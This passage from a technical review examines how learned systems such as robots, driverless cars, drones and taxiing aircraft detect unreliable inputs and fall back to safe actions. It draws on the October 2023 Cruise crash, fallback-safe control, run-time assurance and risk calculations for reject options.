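|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 21% | 0% |
| With shield | 55% | 4% | 17% | 15% | 11% |
| With shield and learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 12% | 8% |

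The shield prevented most collisions, but the robot got stuck more often. Adding the learned ranking reduced this problem because the robot chose more useful actions from those the shield allowed. Zhong and colleagues argue that researchers should always report how often a system uses its fallbacks, since a robot that never moves would have no collisions.

Stopping is a suitable first fallback for a robot arm. An arm that stops above a table can usually stay there safely for as long as necessary, and it can still reverse, replan or wait for a person. These results give little reason to try stopping first in a vehicle.

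For a car, the best first step depends on the road. On a quiet street at 20 km/h, stopping first is usually reasonable. On a motorway at 100 km/h, a stop at 4 m/s² takes 7 seconds and 96 metres, and the car then becomes an obstacle to fast traffic. If it can still follow its lane, it would be safer to slow down moderately and stop only after leaving the motorway or reaching the shoulder. It should request help as soon as it begins to slow down, because a person may take a minute to respond.

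An aeroplane needs almost the reverse order. It must first keep flying under control, then climb away or divert, and stop only after it has landed. A drone that can hover can stop in place like the robot arm, but only until its battery runs low. In general, a good first step leaves as many later steps available as possible. Stopping does this for a robot arm, but an aeroplane that loses too much speed may be unable to recover, divert or wait for advice.

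### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath. Koopman reconstructed the events from an investigation that Cruise had commissioned:

| Seconds from impact with the Cruise car | Event |
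|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The car commands braking and steering |
| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | It detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down |
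| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 6 metres |

The first fallback was right but came too late. The car no longer reliably recognized the pedestrian, but it detected something in the road ahead, treated it as a possible vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, and braked. If it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, it would not have hit her.

The second fallback caused further harm. Cruise had programmed its cars to stay still or pull over after a collision, depending on factors such as the location and severity of the impact. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and tried to leave the traffic lane when it should have stayed still.

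Before the impact, the car treated the unknown object as a possible person, but two seconds later it stopped acting on that cautious assumption and drove off without establishing where that person was. The choice between fallbacks depended on another uncertain classification, and the car had no adequate way to check its reliability. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has established the position of every vulnerable road user nearby, including anyone underneath it.

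Waiting for the remote staff would probably have prevented the dragging. The car began to move a twentieth of a second after it stopped. The staff connected while it was pulling over, and they could see and hear that it had hit someone. Waiting a few seconds would have delayed some traffic, a minor harm after a collision with an unidentified object. Koopman suggests that public criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the decision to make the cars pull over so quickly.

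The manoeuvre might have dragged the pedestrian for up to 30 metres, but the car stopped early because her body resisted its movement and made a wheel slip. The car treated the slip as a fault in its own motion and slowed down, without detecting that someone was trapped. A check that did not depend on identifying the object therefore limited the harm.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car would stay still in the same situation. It estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, that would be once every three and a half months to three years. In its recall notice, the US regulator of vehicle safety, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2023), warned that extra movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury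 or cause another crash.

### Blocked emergency vehicles

A car that stays still can also put people in danger. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. It had documented several cases in which cars drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or firefighters, or did not respond properly to signs such as flashing lights, flares and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and said that emergency scenes are not rare edge cases.

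The letter names no company and does not explain why the cars blocked the road. Some may have stopped as a fallback, while others may not have recognized an emergency vehicle. The San Francisco power cut provides stronger evidence of harm from stopping, because some stopped Waymo cars hindered emergency services. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) also reports complaints from emergency workers in cities including San Francisco and Austin that robotaxis were freezing on active roads.

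California has changed its rules to deal with some of these cases. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, emergency officials can send a manufacturer an electronic order for its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. A car that has stopped because it cannot interpret the scene may be unable to comply unless it has another way to move safely. Designers therefore need to plan how the car will leave a minimal risk condition as well as how it will reach one.

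A fixed rule to stay still would have helped the pedestrian in the Cruise crash but would block an ambulance, while a fixed rule to clear the road would let the ambulance through at the pedestrian's expense. After a possible collision with a person, the car should stay still until a reliable source confirms that it can move. If it has hit nothing and an ambulance is approaching, it should move aside as long as it detects a clear path. If it cannot determine which situation it is in, waiting briefly for a remote assistant is safer than moving at once, but only if an assistant is available.

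### California's freeway restriction

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the agency cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Three Waymo cars had entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

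Waymo had already recalled its software in June after 13 incidents in construction zones, according to Curry's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (2026). It issued another recall in November that covered both closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

The DMV's stated reasons concern cars that kept driving, so the restriction is not evidence that a fallback caused harm. These incidents look more like missed rejections, in which the cars continued normally when they should have treated the scene as unfamiliar. Even if they had, stopping in a freeway lane could have been dangerous. For the cars behind the police vehicles, a safer fallback was to slow down and stay behind them, as a human driver could have done without knowing why the police were there.

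## How can a system make sure that a fallback is always available?

Every fallback works only in some situations. A car can stop for an obstacle only if the obstacle is still far enough away, and a drone can land only if it can reach clear ground. A system that starts looking for a fallback after a rejection may find that none is left. To avoid this, the system can check before each normal action that it will still have a safe fallback if the monitor rejects the next input.

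Suppose a car's camera shows 40 metres of clear road, a new image arrives every 0.1 seconds, and the car can brake at 7 m/s². If the monitor rejects the next image, the car will have travelled for another 0.1 seconds before it brakes. At 80 km/h, it covers 2.2 metres in that time and needs another 35.3 metres to stop, so it may continue. At 90 km/h, it needs 47 metres in total, so it must slow down now, even though nothing is wrong with the current image. The highest speed at which it may continue is about 82 km/h.

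### Recovery sets and recursive feasibility

A fallback has to end in a set of states where the system can remain indefinitely. Control engineers call such a set invariant, meaning that for every state in the set, some permitted command keeps the system in the set. For example, the states in which a car is parked off the road form an invariant set.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) defines a recovery set as a set of safe states that the system can stay inside by following a fixed rule, called the recovery policy. The policy may use only measurements that remain reliable after the learned component fails, and it must work for every disturbance within assumed limits, such as any wind up to a certain strength. For example, a drone that has landed in a field is in a recovery set because it can stay there with its motors off. A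 drone hovering between buildings is not in a recovery set if it can locate the buildings only with its camera.

The check must also keep succeeding. A planner has recursive feasibility if finding a valid plan at one step guarantees that it can find one at the next. The car in the example has this property as long as nothing moves into the road it has already seen, because the rest of its old plan is then a valid new plan. At 80 km/h, it drives 2.2 metres before the next image, which leaves 37.8 metres of visible road. Even if the next image shows no new road, the car can carry out the braking plan it already had, which needs 35.3 metres.

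*Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (2026) requires this property to hold for any mismatch between the planner's model and reality within a set bound. In its layered design, losing feasibility does not make the system unsafe, because the planner can hold its last target, but the system makes no progress until the planner finds a valid plan again.

The check must cover the exact command the system will carry out. *SCRAMPPI* (2026) describes a planner that generates many command sequences, discards those that fail its checks and averages the rest. One safe path may pass a tree on the left and another on the right, but their average leads into the tree. The planner therefore simulates the averaged command for one step and checks that the system can still reach a safe set. If this check fails, it tests the first command of the best single sequence instead.

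### Fallback-safe model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first command, and then plans again with new measurements. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone add a second plan for the case in which the learned component fails. Their controller works in four stages:

1. At every step, it calculates a normal plan and a fallback plan together. The normal plan uses the learned component's estimate of the system's state, such as a drone's position. The fallback plan uses only the measurements that remain reliable, and it must stay safe and end in a recovery set within a fixed number of steps. Both plans must start with the same command.
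2. The controller carries out this shared command and stores the rest of the fallback plan. The monitor then checks the next input. If there is no alarm, the controller makes two new plans.
3. If there is an alarm, the controller carries out the stored fallback plan. It does not make a new one, because the estimate it would start from may be wrong.
4. When the stored plan ends, the system is in the recovery set, and the controller switches to the recovery policy.

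The shared first command keeps the fallback available. By the time an alarm sounds, the system has already carried out the first step of its fallback plan, so it only has to continue that plan.

Sinha and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated drone with a perfect monitor. In one test, the drone's vision failed during a landing. An ordinary controller that assumed its vision was always reliable crashed the drone, while the fallback-safe controller climbed away. In another test, the drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. The fallback-safe controller kept the ground on the near side within reach, then slowed down and crossed only when it had a plan for landing on the far side. A third controller, which planned no fallback until its vision failed and then tried to plan one from the last good position estimate, had to land on the road.

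The proof that this method is safe assumes that the controller starts with a valid pair of plans and that disturbances stay within the specified limits. It also assumes that the measurements used in the fallback are always accurate, so the fallback cannot depend on the sensor or network that failed. The simulated drone could still measure its tilt and speed without its camera. A second camera would not be an adequate backup if fog could blind both.

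The most demanding assumption is that the monitor misses no faults. Sinha and colleagues define a fault as an estimate whose error exceeds a set bound, and the monitor must raise an alarm no later than the first step at which this happens. If it misses a fault, the controller keeps planning from a wrong position estimate. The fallback plan starts from the same estimate, so it may lead the drone into a wall.

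### Waiting for a slow check

The monitor might raise an alarm over a harmless object that it has never seen before, and a slower check could determine whether the system should carry on. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called AESOP that keeps several fallbacks available during such a check.

AESOP's fast detector turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares it with embeddings from earlier, uneventful operation. If none of those is similar, the detector triggers a query to a large language model. The language model either classifies the anomaly as harmless or selects one of several recovery sets, such as an alternative landing site.

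The controller assumes the answer will arrive within K time steps. It calculates one plan for each recovery set, and all these plans must share their first K steps. During the query, the controller follows these shared steps, so every option it had at the time of the alarm is still open when the answer arrives. In practice, the drone usually slows down during these steps. The deadline for reaching a recovery set counts down from the alarm. If it restarted at every step, the drone could postpone its recovery indefinitely.

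To set K for tests with a real quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), the researchers timed 500 queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Responses took 3.1 seconds on average, and 95% arrived within 4.3 seconds, which the researchers used as K. The safety proof assumes that no response takes longer than K, but about one in 20 of the timed responses did. No response was late in the flight tests. A designer should still program a default for late responses. Any of the recovery plans can be that default, since all of them are still possible after K steps.

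The quadrotor's task was to land on a red box. When another drone was on that box, the quadrotor pulled back while it queried the language model, then landed on a blue box. When both boxes were occupied, it flew to a holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground also set off the fast detector, but the language model classified it as harmless and the quadrotor landed as planned.

In 500 simulated scenarios with an assumed maximum delay of 1.5 seconds, AESOP always reached the recovery set that the language model chose. The earlier fallback-safe controller, which makes no allowance for the delay, reached it in 23% of scenarios, and a controller that planned its recovery only after the delay reached it in 15%.

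These results do not show that the language model chose well. In a separate text-based test on an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of hazardous situations and 10% of harmless ones. If the model judges a hazard harmless, AESOP returns to normal operation, and its guarantee that a recovery set remains within reach does not prevent a resulting accident.

Language models newer than those in AESOP still have this delay. In *VLCP* (2026), a frontier model rewrites a robot arm's control code during a task, with a median delay of 18.8 seconds per call. GPT-4 took about as long on average in AESOP's tests, though on a different task. A drone flying at 2.5 metres per second, the average speed in one AESOP simulation, would travel 47 metres in 18.8 seconds.

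Several later designs avoid waiting for an answer in an emergency. FORTRESS, the system presented in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), does the slow work in advance. During normal flight, it asks one model for possible landing places, which takes about 6 seconds, and another for likely hazards, which takes 4 to 16 seconds, and stores the answers. After an alarm, it only has to identify dangerous areas, which takes about 0.01 seconds, and plan a path around them, which takes 1.3 seconds on average.

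FORTRESS reacts faster than a system that has to query a language model, but it looks for a path only after the alarm. If it finds no safe path to one landing place, it tries others, but it does not restrict normal flight to make sure that a safe path will exist. The stored landing places may also be out of date if, for example, people have since walked onto a roof. Combining stored places with AESOP's continuous check would address the lack of a guaranteed path, but the places could still be out of date.

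*Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026) uses a conventional planner to produce feasible paths 5 to 20 times a second, and a slower model that interprets images only to help choose among them. The robot therefore always has a path to follow, even if the model produces no output. The model's advice arrives 1 to 2 seconds late, and the system gives it less weight as it ages.

A slow vessel can wait more easily. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for unusual situations at sea, such as a flag that warns of divers. After an alert, a model either chooses one of several short paths that other software has already checked for open water or makes the boat hold its position. A remote operator can take over at any time.

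The best models took 6 to 59 seconds to respond, and the slowest understood the scenes only slightly better than the fastest. In 40 harbour scenes, 68% of the best selector's choices were acceptable to most human raters, compared with 45% for always holding position. Christensen and colleagues also ran the system five times on a real boat, with a delay of about 30 seconds. A person triggered each alert, so these runs tested the response but not the detection.

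### Run-time assurance

Aviation engineers have a more general method, called run-time assurance, for using a controller that they cannot fully verify. The complex controller flies the aircraft while a monitor checks that the aircraft stays within safe limits. If it is about to leave them, a simple, verified backup takes over. *GURU* (2026) traces the method to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, and cites later uses in flight control and spacecraft.

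*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that a backup only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety. It does not have to do the same job as the main controller, so a backup that can level an aircraft's wings and climb may be enough, even if it cannot find the destination.

The monitor has to switch to the backup before the aircraft reaches the limit. Suppose an aircraft must stay above 300 metres and is descending at 50 metres per second. The backup loses up to 80 metres while it pulls out of the descent, and the monitor checks the altitude ten times a second, so the aircraft can lose another 5 metres between checks. The switching threshold must therefore be at least 385 metres. At 370 metres, the aircraft is still above the limit, but the backup may no longer be able to keep it there.

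This calculation requires a reliable altitude, which a rejected output cannot provide. Standard run-time assurance assumes that the system's state is known exactly or to within a fixed error. Fallback-safe control is designed for cases where this assumption can suddenly fail, so it prepares the fallback plan while the state estimate is still good.

The backup must also not share the main controller's weaknesses, so a second copy of the same neural network would be a poor backup. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear power plants, where the main concern with digital controls is a software fault that affects every identical copy at once. The established defence is to use different designs.

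Regulators are still working out how to apply such methods to learned components. The European and US aviation authorities have published guidance, and the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are developing a joint standard.

### Finding failures on the runway

To switch to a fallback in time, a monitor must be able to identify the situations that lead to failure. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) identifies these situations for a simulated Cessna that steers along a runway using a camera on its right wing. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line, and a simple formula converts these estimates into a steering command.

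The researchers used reachability analysis, which starts with the positions off the runway and works backwards to find every position and heading from which the aircraft would end up there within 10 seconds. The analysis took about 15 hours, including generating the images. They estimated that simulating a million runs would have taken 70 days.

The analysis found failures that would have been hard to guess. At one airport, TaxiNet mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centre line and steered the aircraft off the runway in the morning. The aircraft stayed on course from the same starting point at night, when the marking was too dark to see.

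The researchers then trained a failure detector on 240,000 images, each labelled by whether the aircraft would leave the runway from that position. These labels differed from ones based on TaxiNet's errors. Some large errors were harmless because the aircraft corrected its course later, while some small errors built up until it left the runway. A monitor that rejects only inaccurate estimates can therefore miss dangerous situations and reject harmless ones.

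Whenever the detector flagged an image, the aircraft slowed by 0.01 metres per second, and could eventually stop. This fallback reduced the share of starting conditions that led to failure from 25.75% to 14.83%.

The remaining failures had several causes. If the aircraft started too close to the edge, it could not turn in time. The detector also missed some dangerous images, especially ones that looked almost the same as safe images or had yellow lines, which were absent from its training data. The braking was also very gentle. With the system running 25 times a second, stopping from 5 metres per second would take 20 seconds and 50 metres even if the detector flagged every image. Chakraborty and colleagues tried a second fallback that steered by simulated satellite positioning, and it also greatly reduced failures.

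A stricter detector catches more failures but interrupts more safe runs. In evening conditions absent from the training data, lowering the alarm threshold raised the share of dangerous images detected from 98.0% to 99.2%, averaged over five airports. Overall accuracy fell from 94.3% to 89.8% because the detector flagged more safe images. In clear weather at San Francisco, one of two airports not in the training data, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 72.3%.

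Unlike fallback-safe control, this design does not restrict what the aircraft does before an alarm. The aircraft can therefore reach a position where slowing down no longer helps, even if the detector works perfectly from then on.

### The price of keeping a fallback

Keeping a fallback available makes normal operation slower and more cautious. The car with 40 metres of clear road could drive at up to 82 km/h when it only had to allow for one more image. To be able to hold its speed during a slow check of 4.3 seconds and still stop within the same 40 metres, it could drive at no more than 29 km/h. The limit is higher if the car may slow down during the check, as AESOP's drone did, but then every alarm delays the traffic behind it.

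Allowing for errors in the estimate also reduces the room to manoeuvre. In a taxiing simulation by Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, the aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line. The controller tolerated position errors of up to 1.3 metres, so the estimated position had to stay within 4.7 metres of the line. Tolerating errors of 2.6 metres would reduce that to 3.4 metres. A smaller tolerance leaves more room, but the monitor must raise an alarm for smaller errors. The controller also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, so a single false alarm ends the trip.

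How far ahead the system looks also affects how often it rejects actions unnecessarily. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a monitor that rejects an action if the vehicle could no longer complete its trip afterwards. When the monitor looked only one or two steps ahead, it reacted too late to faults. Looking four steps ahead gave the best balance, but in runs without any faults, the monitor still wrongly rejected 8% of actions and triggered an average of 1.5 fallbacks per run. The false rejection rate rose to 11% at six steps and fell to 2% at eight. The success rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that there were very few runs.

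Whether a system should slow down or wait to keep a fallback available depends on the consequences. A delivery drone loses little by waiting a few seconds before crossing a road, but a car that drives at 29 km/h on a motorway creates a new danger. The car's designers would need a faster check or a fallback that requires less distance, such as moving onto the shoulder.

### When the monitor can miss faults

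No real monitor catches every fault, so the guarantee has to be a probability. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone prove that their system stays safe for a whole run with a probability of at least

1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − D

Here δ is the miss rate that the designer chooses for the monitor, and n is the number of recorded runs with a fault that were used to calibrate it. D measures how much the conditions at the time of a fault differ between calibration and actual use, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (completely different). With δ = 0.08, n = 49 and D = 0, the system stays safe in at least 90% of runs.

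The proof depends only on when the first fault occurs in each run. If the alarm sounds by then, the fallback plan is still valid, and later images don't matter. The guarantee therefore covers the whole run, even though successive images are closely related and would violate the usual assumptions of conformal prediction.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with an aircraft taxiing in changing weather. Its network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings. Without a fallback, the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 example runs in which rain began. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. With the total allowance for missed faults set to 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs in which it braked, it would have run off the runway if it hadn't.

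The 90% figure is cautious because it is calculated as if every run contained a fault. If faults occur in only 1% of runs and the monitor misses at most a tenth of them, at most 0.1% of runs become unsafe. This calculation requires a reliable estimate of how often faults occur, which is hard to get when faults are rare.

Strong guarantees also need a lot of data about failures. To limit the miss rate to one in 1,000, a designer needs at least 1,000 recorded faults, because with fewer, the term 1/(n + 1) alone reaches that limit. The designer also cannot calculate D without further assumptions. If a change of season made D equal to 0.2, the guarantee in the first example would fall from 90% to 70%, possibly without anyone noticing.

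Other recent work reaches similar conclusions. *CENTRY* (2026), which models the risks of AI systems over time, proves that if a controller can always find an action that keeps the predicted risk within its limit, all remaining danger comes from the monitor rating dangerous situations as safe. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) cites an earlier result by Kaczmarek, who derived a limit on the risk of failure from a monitor's measured miss rate, false alarm rate and delay.

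*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) combines a safety certificate from the design stage, which has its own small chance of being wrong, with a limit on the risk at each step. Limits for single steps have to be very strict because the risks can add up. If a system makes ten decisions a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an undetected fault, the total risk could be as high as 3.6% per hour.

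A fallback can't help if the alarm comes too late for the system to recover. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots whose actions are chosen by models that combine vision and language. It compared the time of each alarm with the last moment when a correction could have saved the task. In more than half of the failed attempts where both times could be measured, every monitor raised its alarm too late, partly because that last moment often came very early. In such cases, a better monitor would help less than a controller that keeps the system recoverable for longer.

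## How does a reject option change a risk model?

A reject option removes some danger and adds some, because even a fallback that starts on time can cause harm. To find out which is larger, engineers compare expected losses, multiplying the probability of each outcome by its loss and adding the results. Varshney and Alemzadeh define risk this way, but only when engineers know the probabilities. When they don't, as with many inputs unlike the training data, there is also epistemic uncertainty, which a single expected value can hide.

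A reject option adds a second branch to the calculation:

total risk = P(accept) × average loss on accepted inputs + P(reject) × average loss of the fallback on rejected inputs

The first term is coverage multiplied by selective risk. A designer who reports only selective risk leaves out the second term and so treats every fallback as harmless.

An event tree presents the same calculation as a series of forks. At the first fork, the monitor accepts or rejects an input. If it accepts, the output is right or wrong, and a wrong output may cause harm. If it rejects, reprocessing may produce an answer in time, which is again right or wrong. If there is no answer in time, the system carries out its fallback, which ends safely or causes harm. The probability of each path is the product of the branch probabilities along it.

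Suppose the monitor rejects 5% of inputs and a second model answers 60% of those in time. If 5% of its answers are wrong and 1% of wrong answers cause harm, these answers add 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 1.5 harmful outcomes per 100,000 inputs. The other 40% of rejections trigger a fallback that causes harm in 0.1% of uses, which adds 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.001, or 2 per 100,000. In total, 0.07% of rejections lead to harm.

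### The break-even point

Suppose a classifier without a reject option is wrong on 1% of inputs, and 1% of its errors cause harm. That is 10 harmful outcomes per 100,000 decisions. A monitor that rejects 5% of inputs and removes 80% of the errors would prevent 8 of those outcomes but trigger 5,000 fallbacks. The system is safer only if fewer than 8 of those fallbacks, or 0.16%, cause harm.

| Share of fallbacks that cause harm | Harm from accepted errors, per 10 million inputs | Harm from fallbacks | Total |
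|---|---|---|---|
| No reject option | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 500 | 700 |
| 0.16% | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 200 | 5,000 | 5,200 |

The 0.16% figure is the share of rejected outputs that would have caused harm. The monitor rejects 5% of inputs, which removes errors on 0.8% of all inputs, so 16% of the rejected outputs would have been wrong, and 1% of those would have caused harm. The other 84% of rejections are false and expose the system to the fallback's dangers without preventing an error.

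A stricter threshold can make the system more dangerous even though it lets fewer errors through. Suppose that rejecting 10% of inputs instead of 5% raises the share of errors removed from 80% to 90%. The extra rejections remove errors on only another 0.1% of inputs, so they reduce total risk only if the fallback causes harm in less than 0.02% of its uses. If the fallback causes harm in 0.05% of its uses, the total risk is 4.5 in 100,000 when the monitor rejects 5% of inputs and 6 in 100,000 when it rejects 10%. Both are lower than the original 10 in 100,000, so a designer could overlook that the stricter threshold is worse.

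The break-even point also depends on the severity of each kind of harm. If the collisions that fallbacks cause are usually minor rear-end ones, a designer might weight each at a tenth of a collision caused by a misclassification. The limit would then rise from 0.16% to 1.6%. These weights are value judgements, so designers should calculate the result for several of them.

*RESCUE* derives a similar limit for robot arms that stop, reset and start their task again after an alarm. Stopping a doomed attempt early saves time, but a false alarm leads to an unnecessary reset and a new attempt. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts would fail, and stopping each one immediately saves time worth a quarter of a reset, for a total of 25 resets. If each false alarm wastes the equivalent of 1.2 resets, false alarms on only 21 of the 900 attempts that would have succeeded (2.3%) cancel the saving.

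In the paper's tests, even an ideal detector that recognized every failure immediately could interrupt only 2.0–3.3% of successful attempts before it did worse than having no monitor. A real monitor tuned to a 5% false-alarm rate increased the combined time and resets per completed task compared with having no monitor. The real monitors passed conventional measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of them did better than never intervening in the 15 comparisons of time and resets. The analysis counts only time and resets, and more false alarms would be justified for a robot whose failures could injure someone.

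### Why a rejection has no fixed cost

Chow's rule reduces the whole rejected branch to one number, c. Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and recomputing the value of machine learning models*, do much the same when they compare classifiers. They give a correct answer a value of 1, an error a value of −k and a rejection a value of 0. If the classifier rejects a share ρ of inputs and is right on a share α of the rest, its average value is

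V = (1 − ρ)(α − k(1 − α))

A negative value means the system would do better to reject everything. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, it should answer when its confidence is above k/(k + 1), which is Chow's threshold with c = 1/(k + 1). For k = 8, the threshold is 0.89.

The study applied this formula to language tasks such as recognizing hate speech and judging whether product reviews were positive. These were the results for reviews of kitchen products:

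| Model | Accuracy without rejection | Value at k = 1 | Value at k = 4 | Value at k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SieBERT (language model) | 86.5% | 0.730 | 0.328 | −0.195 |
| GPT-3 (language model) | 85.3% | 0.706 | 0.464 | 0.308 |
| Multi-task tri-training (neural network) | 82.1% | 0.642 | 0.235 | −0.192 |
| Logistic regression | 78.2% | 0.565 | 0.176 | 0.060 |

The most accurate model had the lowest value at k = 8 because it was often confident when it was wrong, so those errors passed the threshold. Sayin and colleagues then recalibrated the two simpler models by rescaling their scores before the softmax. At k = 8, the neural network's value rose from −0.192 to 0.102 and logistic regression's from 0.060 to 0.153. Logistic regression was still the better of the two, despite its lower accuracy.

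In *Bringing Machine Learning Classifiers Into Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sayin, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to data on failure prediction, intrusion detection and error detection. They also found that accounting for the costs of errors and rejections often led to a different choice of classifier than standard measures did. In their design, a rejection triggers a mitigation strategy in the surrounding system, so the cost of a rejection depends on what that strategy does.

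A single rejection cost is suitable for an office that sends every unclear customer request to the same support desk. In a moving system, the rejection cost is a function c(s, t, a) of the system's state s, the time t it has already waited and the fallback a it uses.

Averaging risk over all states can obscure an increase in one of them. Suppose a car's only fallback is to stop, and a stop causes harm in 0.01% of cases on quiet streets and 1% on motorways. If 90% of the car's decisions and 90% of its rejections occur on quiet streets, stops cause harm in 0.11% of cases on average, which is below the break-even point of 0.16%. The reject option therefore reduces the overall risk from 10 to about 7.5 in 100,000. If the classifier and monitor perform equally well on both kinds of road, however, it raises the risk on motorways from 10 to 52 in 100,000, so the car needs a different fallback there.

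The average must also weight each location by its share of rejections, not by how much time the car spends there. If 30% of rejections occurred on motorways, the average harm per fallback would be 0.31%, nearly twice the break-even point.

The loss from rejecting inputs can also increase abruptly with time. In the earlier example of a car braking for an obstacle 25 metres ahead, the car avoids a collision if it waits 0.8 seconds before braking, but hits the obstacle at 15 km/h if it waits 0.9 seconds. Multiplying the number of rejected images by a fixed loss would count the eighth and ninth equally, although only the ninth makes a collision unavoidable.

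The risk after a rejection also depends on the fallback. *RESCUE* restored simulated robots to saved moments in failed attempts and tried different responses. In one setting, 14 of 66 failed attempts contained a moment from which the robot could still probably succeed by continuing. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery, which paused, released the object if necessary and drew the arm back. In other settings, the same recovery made success less likely. Engineers therefore cannot estimate how much a recovery would change the risk without knowing the robot and its task.

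*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for software agents that use tools. Two actions may both have a 20% chance of being wrong, but a failed search is easy to repeat, while a mistaken money transfer may be irreversible. For each action, the method multiplies the probability of failure by the severity of the consequences and adds the overhead of the available checks. It can run the action directly, verify it first, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) or ask a person for approval. Sandboxes are available only for reversible changes, and approval only for irreversible actions with serious consequences.

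A simulation compared this method with a gate that ranked actions only by their probability of failure. Both could use the same checks and used the same amount of computing. Seriously harmful errors occurred in 14.75% of 20-action tasks with the gate and 7.02% with the method. The rate rose to 15.53% when the method could only verify actions, so most of the benefit came from matching the check to the action. A simpler rule that ranked actions by probability of failure times consequence did slightly better, at 5.82%, but it sent 12.6% of actions to a person instead of 8.7%.

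The simulation assumed that verification left 42% of errors in place, a sandbox 15% and human approval 4%. These assumed rates determine the loss in the rejected branch, so the results compare ways of allocating checks but do not show how safe a real agent would be. If tired reviewers approved most requests without reading them, asking for approval would be much less useful.

### Two analyses of weld inspection

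Weld inspection is simpler to analyse because engineers can put prices on the outcomes. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to examine X-ray images of welds. (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable", a British principle for deciding when further risk reduction would cost too much for the benefit.) In manual inspection, a person examines every image for £350. In automated inspection, a neural network classifies every image without human review. In the hybrid method, the network classifies every image, and a person checks those in which it predicts cracking or lack of penetration (weld metal missing from the joint).

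Repairs cost from £500 to £3,000. If nobody repairs a weld with lack of penetration, the failure costs about £97,500 on average in the model. An unrepaired crack costs half as much and porosity, or gas holes in the metal, a tenth. The analysis gives these expected costs per image:

| True condition of the weld | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
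| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid method is cheapest for sound welds, and manual inspection is cheapest for all three kinds of defect, so the best choice depends on how common defects are. If the three kinds are equally common, the hybrid method is cheapest overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. This threshold is 82.4% if all defects are porosity and 87.2% if they are all cracks.

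The hybrid method does poorly on defective welds because it sends the wrong images to the inspector. The network made 15 errors in the test set of 246 images. Nine of these were defective welds that it labelled as sound, and the hybrid method never sends images with that label to the inspector. It would send 124 images for review and catch only 2 of the 15 errors. A reject option based on low confidence might select more useful images, but Di Francesco and colleagues did not test one.

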